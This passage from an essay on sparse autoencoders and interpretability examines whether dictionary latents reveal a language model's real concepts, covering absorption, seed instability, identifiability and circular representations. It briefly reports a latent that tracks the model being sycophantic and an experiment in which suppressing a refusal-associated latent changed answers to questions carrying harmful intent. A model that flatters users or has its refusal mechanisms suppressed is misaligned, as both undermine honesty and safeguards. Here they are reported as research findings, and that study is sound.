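6. Mechanistic faithfulness. An explanation in terms of features predicts the results of interventions that the researchers didn't use to construct it.

A result at one level doesn't automatically establish the levels before it. In the example, both ways of rebuilding (3, 4) would achieve functional substitution, because both would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If only one of them uses the network's own features, we can't identify it by substitution.

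### The landmark dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Huben and colleagues (2024) made sparse autoencoders popular by applying them to small transformers. According to Korznikov and colleagues, these teams found latents for topics such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. This is evidence that the transformers represent those topics and, where a latent tracks its topic closely, that the information is accessible.

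Templeton and colleagues (2024) then trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million ever became active. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes its best-known latent, which responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this latent, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge.

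Shi and colleagues count such interventions as evidence that the individual latents are causally deployed. But Templeton and colleagues selected successful examples and tuned the steering strength by hand. The dictionary also had gaps. Just over half of London's boroughs seemed to have their own latent, and Templeton and colleagues expected the full inventory of features to be orders of magnitude larger.

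Games allow a stricter test, because the true state of the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. Their best autoencoders scored 0.85 for rebuilding the position from precise latents, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a model with random weights. The latents therefore captured something the model had learned, but not all of it, since linear probes scored 0.98.

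There is also evidence that latents are better units of explanation than neurons. Marks and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a small model that make verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of this behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues extended this approach to whole chains of computation, using a method they called circuit tracing. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on an 18-layer model. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the output of the multilayer perceptrons (the sublayers that process each token separately) at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw a graph of which latents influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

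The replacement model is built to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. An error term at every token and layer supplies whatever the latents miss, and the attention patterns come from the original model. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the match as functional substitution and leave open whether the replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original.

The strongest evidence that sparse autoencoders can identify separate features still comes from artificial data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 made-up features. A training method called Group Bias Adaptation recovered all of them when its settings covered the range of frequencies at which the features occurred, but only 3.9 per cent when the settings didn't.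 A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent with 20 active latents and 23.4 per cent with 50. An autoencoder with slightly wrong settings can therefore miss most of the features even when separate features exist, and nobody knows the right settings for a language model.

### Random directions and simple baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of quality would reveal such a failure. They first made artificial activation vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 feature directions, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered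 43 per cent and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

They then trained autoencoders on real activations but restricted what each could learn. In the "soft-frozen" version, every latent's direction had to keep a dot product of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored almost as well as ordinary autoencoders:

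| Measure | Soft-frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last measure involves, for example, making a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

The limit of 0.8 still lets a soft-frozen latent move a long way towards a real feature. If $r$ is the latent's random starting direction and $t$ is a feature's direction at right angles to it, then $0.8r + 0.6t$ satisfies the limit and has a dot product of 0.6 with $t$. A random direction in this layer would typically have a dot product of only about 0.02 with $t$.

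The version with completely fixed directions is a cleaner test, although its encoder could still learn when each latent should be active. Its results are more mixed. It matched a fully trained autoencoder at detecting concepts with one latent, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison, but it explained only 58 per cent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. Shi and colleagues add that a frozen dictionary did markedly worse than trained ones in a test by Makelov and colleagues, which allowed only a few edits to a well-understood circuit.

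Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a judgment of autoencoders themselves, and that seems right. A good score for detecting a concept is weak evidence about the learned directions, because among tens of thousands of latents some will match the concept by chance.

People are also good at finding patterns in anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated particular coordinates of an older language model, BERT. The annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the coordinates and for 82 per cent of random directions, but for only 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. ("How much of an activation can be put into words?" covers automatic labels for latents, which face a similar problem.)

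Another way to evaluate latents is to compare probes trained on them with probes trained on the original activations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) did this on 113 datasets, including cases where latents might be expected to help because the labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong. Probes on the latents did better on some datasets, but in every condition they did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the original activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that some of the more favourable results come from comparisons with a weak baseline that uses only the last token's activations.

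Better autoencoders have done little to change this so far. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats earlier autoencoders on a standard benchmark but improves on them only marginally on the same 113 datasets.

These results matter for anyone who wants to detect a known concept, but they are weaker evidence about the network's own units. In Thorpe's local code for coloured shapes, a probe could detect red by adding up four units, although the code had no separate unit for red. A dictionary that recovered all sixteen units would need four latents to do the same. So a probe can outperform any single latent because the concept we chose isn't one of the network's units. The comparison also doesn't test the main attraction of a dictionary, that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

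### What the latents leave out

The reconstruction $\hat h$ is never exact, and researchers sometimes call the remainder "dark matter". In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the latents explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, which leaves up to 35 per cent. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the unexplained share falls as the number of latents $N$ grows. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the formula

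$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}.$$

This gives 31 per cent for 16,384 latents and 22 per cent for about a million. According to the formula, no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6 per cent, but that floor is extrapolated beyond the sizes they tested.

Some of the remainder comes from imperfect training, including the shrinkage described above, and some probably consists of rare features that the dictionary hasn't learned. Engels and colleagues suggest that it also has a dense component, which isn't a sum of a few features. A linear function of the activation vector could partly predict the remainder, so it isn't just noise. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

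The amount of variance an autoencoder fails to reconstruct is a poor guide to how much the missing part matters. Braun and colleagues (2024) found a direction with very high variance that had almost no effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around this direction, while one trained to preserve both the model's output and later activations used two.

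Circuit tracing instead measures the gap by its influence on the output. In the 18-layer model, 39 per cent of the weighted influence from input to output passed through an error term, compared with 63 per cent when each layer had a separate transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

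These percentages can't be converted into one another, but they make it hard to claim that an activation vector consists of the concepts on the autoencoder's list. Listing a sentence's words in order leaves nothing out, whereas the autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of the activation. Marks and colleagues found that their model's performance collapsed when they removed these reconstruction errors from the residual stream, so the model uses at least part of what the autoencoder misses.

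### Do latents cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin complained that the components of a vector are imaginary and therefore can't cause anything. Autoencoders make it possible to test this by changing one component at a time. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation vector or fix the latent's activation at a chosen value. To ablate a latent, they set its activation to zero. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain how to do this without also deleting the unexplained remainder. If $z'$ contains the new activations, the edited vector is

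$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

so everything the autoencoder missed stays in place.

Suppressing one latent can have a large effect on a model's answers. In an experiment that Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported in November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the researchers added harmful intent to the questions, and rose to 93 per cent when they also suppressed a single latent associated with refusal. They didn't test broadly for side effects.

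Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found large effects with a different kind of dictionary. It has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, based on how strongly the activations affect the chance of producing that token. They split concept vectors into a part made from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part typically contained only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. But when they swapped this part between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. Nobody appears to have replicated this yet, and the models are proprietary.

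These experiments answer the complaint on an ordinary understanding of causes, where a component causes an output if changing that component alone reliably changes the output. But they don't yet show that the latents are constituents in the way words are, because pushing an activation vector in almost any direction has some effect on the output. Even the dictionaries with completely random directions allowed some successful edits of facts.

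A successful edit can also work through a route that the model never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which we can reproduce with two units. Suppose the first unit is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but has no effect on later units. The second unit controls the output but is always 0. A researcher copies the component along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ from a vector with the concept, (1, 0), to a vector without it, (0, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5). The second unit is now active and the output changes, even though the model never used the concept to produce its output. The researcher could wrongly conclude that this is the direction the model uses for the concept.

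Ablation can also make a latent seem unused when the model normally uses it. If the model has two routes to the same answer, ablating a latent on one of them may have no effect.

A more informative test is whether steering changes only what it should. Wu and colleagues (2025) scored steering methods from 0 to 2 for whether the model mentioned the target concept while writing fluently and following instructions. Prompting scored 0.894 and autoencoder latents 0.165. Even a simple baseline, the difference between average activations with and without the concept, scored 0.239. Part of the problem was choosing the right latent. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected latents using labelled examples, steering worked almost as well as a fine-tuning method, though still worse than prompting.

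So these experiments answer the complaint about causation better than they answer Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection, that a vector has no unique decomposition. A defender of Fodor could add that the only explicit token in these experiments is a unit of the autoencoder, which isn't part of the model. The model itself contains only a direction, and whether that direction counts as a part of the representation depends on what the later layers do with it.

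### Concept or detector?

A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge might be the model's concept of the bridge, or it might only detect that the bridge has come up. A latent can even match a feature's direction without detecting the feature. Bal (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data and found 22 features whose directions closely matched those of latents. In a well-trained dictionary, two of the matching latents never activated when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded dictionary.

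Chalmers thinks many latents seem to correspond to concepts, but that for some this isn't clear. Templeton and colleagues found one that is active when the model is being sycophantic. People can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so this latent may track a trait of the model's behaviour and not anything the model represents. Another is active when code is unsafe, which seems closer to a whole proposition, "this code is unsafe", than to a single concept. Others might stand for attitudes such as uncertainty. Chalmers therefore prefers the neutral word "feature" for whatever an interpretable latent corresponds to.

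One can test for some of these differences. If a latent only detects the bridge, its activation should depend on the input, and changing it needn't affect what the model concludes. If it is a concept in Shea's sense, a component of reasoning that gives access to stored information, activating it should also let the model use facts about the bridge, such as its colour and city, for different purposes. The model's obsessive talk about the bridge is some evidence of this, but a direction that merely made the words "Golden Gate" more likely could produce much of the same behaviour. It would be stronger evidence if replacing the latent with one for another bridge changed the model's answers about location, colour and length to match. The fact-editing benchmark does something similar, but it transfers many latents at once, so it doesn't show that any one of them has this role.

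Even a perfect dictionary of concepts would leave out how they combine. Chalmers points out that a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. A list of active latents is like a list of the words in a sentence without their order. Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with methods that detect binding, such as those that build on Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors, but so far those methods cover only simple cases like who lives in which country.

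## Is there one correct way to decompose an activation?

Suppose a layer with two units represents "animal" with the direction (1, 0), and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog. A text about a cat gives the vector (1, 0), a text about a dog gives (1, 1), and a text about taxes gives (0, 0). One dictionary for this layer has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another has (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both rebuild all three vectors exactly, but they describe dogs differently:

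| Text about | Vector | Active latents, first dictionary | Active latents, second dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | (1, 0) | "animal" | "animal" |
| a dog | (1, 1) | "animal" and "dog" | "dog" |
| taxes | (0, 0) | none | none |

The second dictionary is sparser because it uses at most one latent at a time. It also has the lower penalty if every direction must have length 1. For a dog, the first dictionary's activations add up to 2, while the second dictionary's dog direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 1.41. Training that rewards sparsity therefore favors the second dictionary, even though its "animal" latent does not activate on dogs. The encoder can keep that latent off for dogs by computing $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$, which is 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog.

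Sparsity was supposed to be a way to choose the right decomposition from the many that fit an activation. In this example it leads us to the wrong one, and we know this only because we decided in advance what the directions meant.

### Absorption and splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this effect feature absorption, because the latent for the specific feature absorbs the direction of the general one. They first produced it with four made-up features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the autoencoder learned the equivalent of our second dictionary for that pair and still recovered the other two. So absorption can occur even when the feature directions don't overlap and the dictionary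 has one latent for each feature.

A continuous range of dictionaries also lies between our two. Shi and colleagues point out that for any $\delta$ from 0 to 1, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(\delta, 1)$ rebuild all three vectors exactly, with the "animal" latent at $1 - \delta$ on dogs. The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, so training can move from the first dictionary to the second in small steps without making the reconstruction worse.

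Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81, but it didn't activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" did, and its direction had a small component along the direction of a probe for the letter S. This component was about a fifth as large as the "S" latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's tendency to give the right first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the S component from the latent before ablating it.

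They report absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. According to Shi and colleagues, mean rates reached about 0.35 and rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. But those rates depend on three thresholds set by hand, come with no estimate of false positives, and cover only first letters, so we can't use them as a general error rate for latents.

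In a related effect called feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. One of the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries had a latent for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for a lower-case "l". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since the two latents are easy to find and together cover the letter. However, splitting doesn't have to reflect a distinction that the model makes. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial vectors from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents, for nearly every penalty they tried.

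Using a small dictionary isn't enough to avoid these errors. An autoencoder with fewer latents than features tends to merge features that often occur together, which researchers call hedging. This merging isn't always an error, because the model itself might have merged the features.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are trained to rebuild the activation from a first group of latents alone, from a larger group that includes the first, and so on. Suppose the first group in our example contains only "animal". On a dog, the squared error is 2 if this latent is inactive and 1 if it activates, so training now encourages it to activate on dogs. The remedy is imperfect even in this example, because if one animal in ten is a dog, the best single direction is about 6 degrees away from (1, 0), towards (1, 1). Shi and colleagues also object that nesting imposes a hierarchy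 in advance and doesn't show that the model uses one.

### Do larger dictionaries reach the basic units?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

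To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries something the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates something already represented, and the old latent has to be removed first. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure" that resembled nothing in the autoencoder with 768. In all, 657 of its latents had no close counterpart there. The smaller autoencoders were therefore incomplete, and larger ones kept learning new latents.

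Larger dictionaries also combined latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. In Thorpe's terms, the larger dictionary has turned a semi-local code into a local one, even though the network's own code hasn't changed.

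"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents can be broken into smaller parts. It used "meta-SAEs", autoencoders trained on the directions of another autoencoder's latents instead of on activations. A meta-SAE with 2,304 latents described 49,152 directions, using about four latents for each. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

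But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The other 45 per cent could include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Shi and colleagues also note that the method analyses only the directions and doesn't test whether the network ever uses the parts separately. So Leask and colleagues have shown that latents can be divided further, but not that the network divides them this way.

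### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If there were one best dictionary and training reliably found it, the seed wouldn't matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and paired the latents in the two dictionaries one-to-one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once using the latents' encoder weights and once using their directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) of at least 0.7 each time.

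By this standard, two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared 30 per cent of their latents. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, dictionaries of about 32,000 latents shared 42 per cent. Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in one dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these weren't obviously failures. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

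These percentages vary with the method. Shi and colleagues report a control by Leask and colleagues in which 94 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in a second run. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with smaller dictionaries, longer training and autoencoders that use the older penalty on total activation, and less with the newer TopK design.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at which latents fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

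The unstable latents had little effect individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstructions and put the results back into the model. Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable latents activate less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

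The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same subspace, the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding them. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in 32 dimensions with eighty artificial features whose directions were spread over the whole space and twenty that lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the eighty almost every time, but the latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover the same plane.

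In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the latents use, was 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's width, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable latents. The subspace is reproducible but far too big to represent a single concept. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

A stable latent isn't necessarily correct either. Our second dictionary has a lower penalty than the first, so training could find it every time. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the most stable autoencoders used the penalty on total activation, and 76 to 81 per cent of their latents were stable. But that same penalty stopped "animal" from activating on dogs.

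### When can one recover the true directions?

Identifiability theorems state conditions under which data determine the directions behind them. Suppose a layer really does have the form $h = Wf$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. These directions are identifiable if every other dictionary $W'$ that fits the data and meets the theorem's assumptions has the form

$$W' = WPS,$$

where $P$ only changes the order of the directions and $S$ only changes their lengths. This is the kind of recovery that Klindt and colleagues expect from sparse coding when the features are sparse enough.

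Whether an activation has a unique decomposition also depends partly on which features occur together, because two features are easier to tell apart if each sometimes occurs without the other. Suppose the network represents a robot dog as a dog that isn't an animal, with the vector (0, 1). The first dictionary can still rebuild this vector. The second would need to subtract "animal" from "dog", but latents can't have negative activations. Any other pair of directions either can't rebuild one of the vectors or needs more active latents, so the first dictionary is now the sparsest pair.

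But if we allow a third latent, the ambiguity returns. A dictionary with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) can represent every vector with just one latent, including the vectors for ordinary dogs. We can rule out this dictionary only if we know how many features there are, and nobody knows that for a language model.

Klindt and colleagues hope to start from the features of the world instead of the network's directions. They cite a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024) that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a perfectly trained classifier represents the underlying variables up to a linear transformation. Sparse coding would then undo that transformation. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the two steps are not fully compatible. The theorem requires as many dimensions as variables, which rules out superposition. It also assumes that the variables are dense and lie on a sphere,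 whereas sparse coding needs sparse variables.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified sparse autoencoder with no sparsity penalty or bias terms, for features arranged in opposite pairs or polygons. Using the network's own feature directions is an optimal solution, but the autoencoder can still return the wrong feature values. In one example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart and values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

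Part of this error is unavoidable, because the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same vector, like the dark red and the salmon in the earlier colour example. But the autoencoder doesn't find 0.4 and 0.2 either, although a search for the sparsest exact solution would. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where features almost never occur together. Their proof that the solution is unique also requires exactly as many latents as features. They propose giving less weight to the most heavily shared dimensions, which improved recovery in their experiments.

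Tang and colleagues study a broader class of methods, including transcoders and crosscoders, in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They describe the training problem as piecewise biconvex. Roughly, if we fix which latents are active, finding the best encoder for given directions is a convex problem, meaning that any local optimum is also a global one. The same is true of finding the best directions for a given encoder. Finding both at once is not a convex problem, so training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Shi and colleagues report that the analysis also shows how the objective itself can lead to absorption and to latents that never activate. Better optimization would help training find better solutions to the objective, but it wouldn't help if the objective favors the wrong dictionary.

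### Do many good dictionaries mean there is no fact?

Many dictionaries fit an activation equally well, in the sense that they reconstruct it accurately with few latents. If something else about the network gives us a reason to prefer one of them, it doesn't follow that there is no fact about which concepts the activation contains.

The artificial experiments have a correct decomposition, because the experimenters put four features into the data. The autoencoder still learned a different set when one feature depended on another, so the existence of several good dictionaries doesn't show that there is no right one. Klindt and colleagues suggest that a similar failure to recover the features may explain the differences between seeds. An ordinary autoencoder's encoder is too simple to recover features optimally, and in earlier work a more powerful encoder recovered more of them.

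Nobody put the features into a language model, though, so a defender of this view has to say what makes one dictionary right. The best candidate is Guarini's answer for tensor products, that the right division is the one the rest of the system uses. Suppose one later unit, for "breathes", takes input only from the first unit in our example, and another, for "barks", takes input only from the second. Removing the first dictionary's "dog" latent turns off "barks" and leaves "breathes" on, while removing the second dictionary's "dog" latent turns off both. So the first dictionary matches the separate effects of the two units. The experiment on "short" gives similar evidence from a real model, since the letter S affected the spelling through one direction that the dictionary had split between two latents.

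A system's responses can also reveal directions that its activations alone don't determine. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Liu (2026) for functions that apply a separate response curve to each of several directions and add the results. An algorithm that chooses the inputs and observes the outputs can recover the directions, even when they outnumber the dimensions.

But the same dictionary may not fit how every later layer uses the vector. A unit for "might be a cat" could use weights of 1 and −1, and applying a ReLU to its weighted input would give exactly the second dictionary's "animal" latent. If a layer feeds thousands of units, the first dictionary may fit how some of them use the vector and the second may fit others. There would then be facts about how the network uses the vector, but no single list of its parts.

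Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest looking for the facts at a coarser level. Perhaps the network determines a subspace but not the directions within it. Both of our dictionaries cover the same plane, for example. This would explain why unstable latents change while their subspace doesn't, but it gives up much of the comparison with language. If only the plane is real, "animal" and "dog" aren't separate items within it. The proposal is also informative only for small subspaces, because any two dictionaries that cover the whole layer trivially agree about the layer as a whole. ("Are some neural contents continuous rather than discrete?" covers subspaces that contain circles and other curves.)

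Paulo and Belrose instead regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing its size to suit the task. On this view, dictionaries are like units of measurement. Temperature is real even though we can give it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Our two dictionaries fit this comparison well because we can convert between them exactly. The first dictionary's "animal" value is the sum of the second's "animal" and "dog" values.

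The comparison to temperature scales fits real dictionaries less well. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings contain the same information, but larger dictionaries contain latents that smaller ones lack, and each dictionary leaves part of the activation unexplained. Dictionaries are more like maps at different scales, which can be useful for different purposes and can also be wrong. Some dictionaries that look good are also less informative about the network than others. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the descriptions of the latents could still score well, but few latents were stable.

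The argument from non-uniqueness therefore fails as a general argument, because it treats reconstruction as the only relevant evidence. But neither the theorems nor the experiments establish that a language model's activations have a unique decomposition. The case is stronger for individual features that researchers have traced to specific effects than for the complete list of features that a dictionary seems to provide.

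### Do words have a unique analysis?

Words don't always have one correct decomposition either. "Unlockable", like "old men and women", has two meanings depending on how it is divided, but dividing a phrase differently doesn't always change its meaning. English speakers once said "a napron", and later generations divided the same sounds into "an apron" but meant the same garment. In "cranberry", "berry" recurs in other words but "cran" hardly does, so it's unclear whether "cran" is a meaningful part. The same difficulty arises with a feature that never occurs without another.

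Meanings are even harder to divide. Klindt and colleagues ask which word doesn't belong among "apple", "orange" and "android". The answer is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. Although "apple" is a single word in both cases, someone breaking it down into features would get different answers for different purposes, as with the parts of the Einstein latent.

English also treats dogs much as our second dictionary does. We usually say "a dog", and the word doesn't contain "animal". But English speakers know that "animal" still applies to dogs when nobody says it. An inactive "animal" latent is misleading only if we take it to mean that the network doesn't represent the dog as an animal. To find out whether it does, we have to look at the whole vector and what later layers do with it.

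## Are some neural contents continuous rather than discrete?

Contents like "dog" and "animal" could each have an entry in a dictionary. Temperature and time of day are harder to fit because they don't divide naturally into entries. If a network represents them as continuous quantities, some of its contents lack discreteness, the first mark of language-like division.

### Thermometers and numerals

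Philosophers usually describe this contrast as one between analogue and digital representation, but they define those terms differently. Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), defined them by the vehicles, the symbols that do the representing. A scheme of symbols is analogue if there is always a third symbol between any two, so that no measurement could settle exactly which symbol one has, and digital if one can tell the symbols apart. A mercury column is analogue because between any two heights there is another, which stands for a different temperature. A two-digit display is digital because nothing comes between "21" and "22".

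In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske instead defined the distinction by the information a signal carries. A signal carries a piece of information in analogue form if it also carries more specific information about the same thing, and in digital form if it doesn't. Suppose a warning light comes on above 20 degrees. The light carries in digital form the information that it is warmer than 20 degrees. The mercury column carries this in analogue form, since it also shows how much warmer it is. A display that reads "23" does the same, so with respect to "warmer than 20 degrees" the numeral is analogue by Dretske's definition, although it is digital by Goodman's.

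Discreteness is closer to Goodman's concern. Strictly speaking, no activation in a computer is analogue in his sense, because the computer stores it with a finite number of bits. Even a mercury thermometer fails this strict test, because mercury consists of atoms. It is more useful to ask whether an activation between two others represents a content between theirs.

Neural content can look continuous in three ways. First, a feature can vary in strength along one direction. The linear representation hypothesis already allows this, and the feature can still be discrete, just as a word is the same word whether spoken loudly or quietly. Second, a feature's values can lie on a curve, so that each value has its own direction and distance from the origin can still represent strength. Third, a concept can cover a region with fuzzy edges, as "red" covers a range of hues. The space is then continuous,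 but a definite number of concepts may still divide it up.

### Days on a circle

The best-known curves in language models are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place would split in the first way, and breeds of dog with one direction each would split in the second. A circle does neither. If the days of the week are numbered $k = 0$ to 6, their positions on a circle are

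$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

and each coordinate restricts the other. For example, if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

Engels et al. grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions and rebuilt GPT-2's activations from one group at a time. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order. They then asked larger models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 despite having the circles, so a model can have such a representation without being able to calculate with it.

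To test whether the larger models used the circles, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also varied the distance from the centre, and the results suggest that Mistral uses the angle to identify the day.

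The days sit in seven clusters with nothing in between, so this could still be a discrete code whose seven items happen to form a ring. Engels and colleagues therefore gave Mistral phrases like "very early on Monday", which shifted the activations towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday", which shifted them towards Tuesday. So in-between positions have in-between contents, although this experiment didn't test whether the model uses the difference.

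*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around a circle of months. Asked for six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number, such as 14 (or, oddly, 114), in over 60 per cent of cases and never a month. Totals of 9 and 21 also remained distinct, although both mean September and would be the same point on a circle of months.

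This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because changing the starting month should change the answer however the model adds. The circle represents the month, but the addition happens elsewhere. The totals are represented on other circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle of period $T$ puts the number $n$ at an angle of $360° \times n/T$, so 4 and 14 are both at 144 degrees on the circle of period 10, but at about 14 and 50 degrees on the circle of period 100. Together the circles work a little like the digits of a numeral, except that positions on each circle vary continuously. Feucht and colleagues had to exaggerate these features tenfold to steer the model's answers, so later layers may use other information too.

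### Counting characters

A quantity that can take more values than the day of the week is a better test of continuity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to compute the length of the current line, the document's line width and whether the next word will fit.

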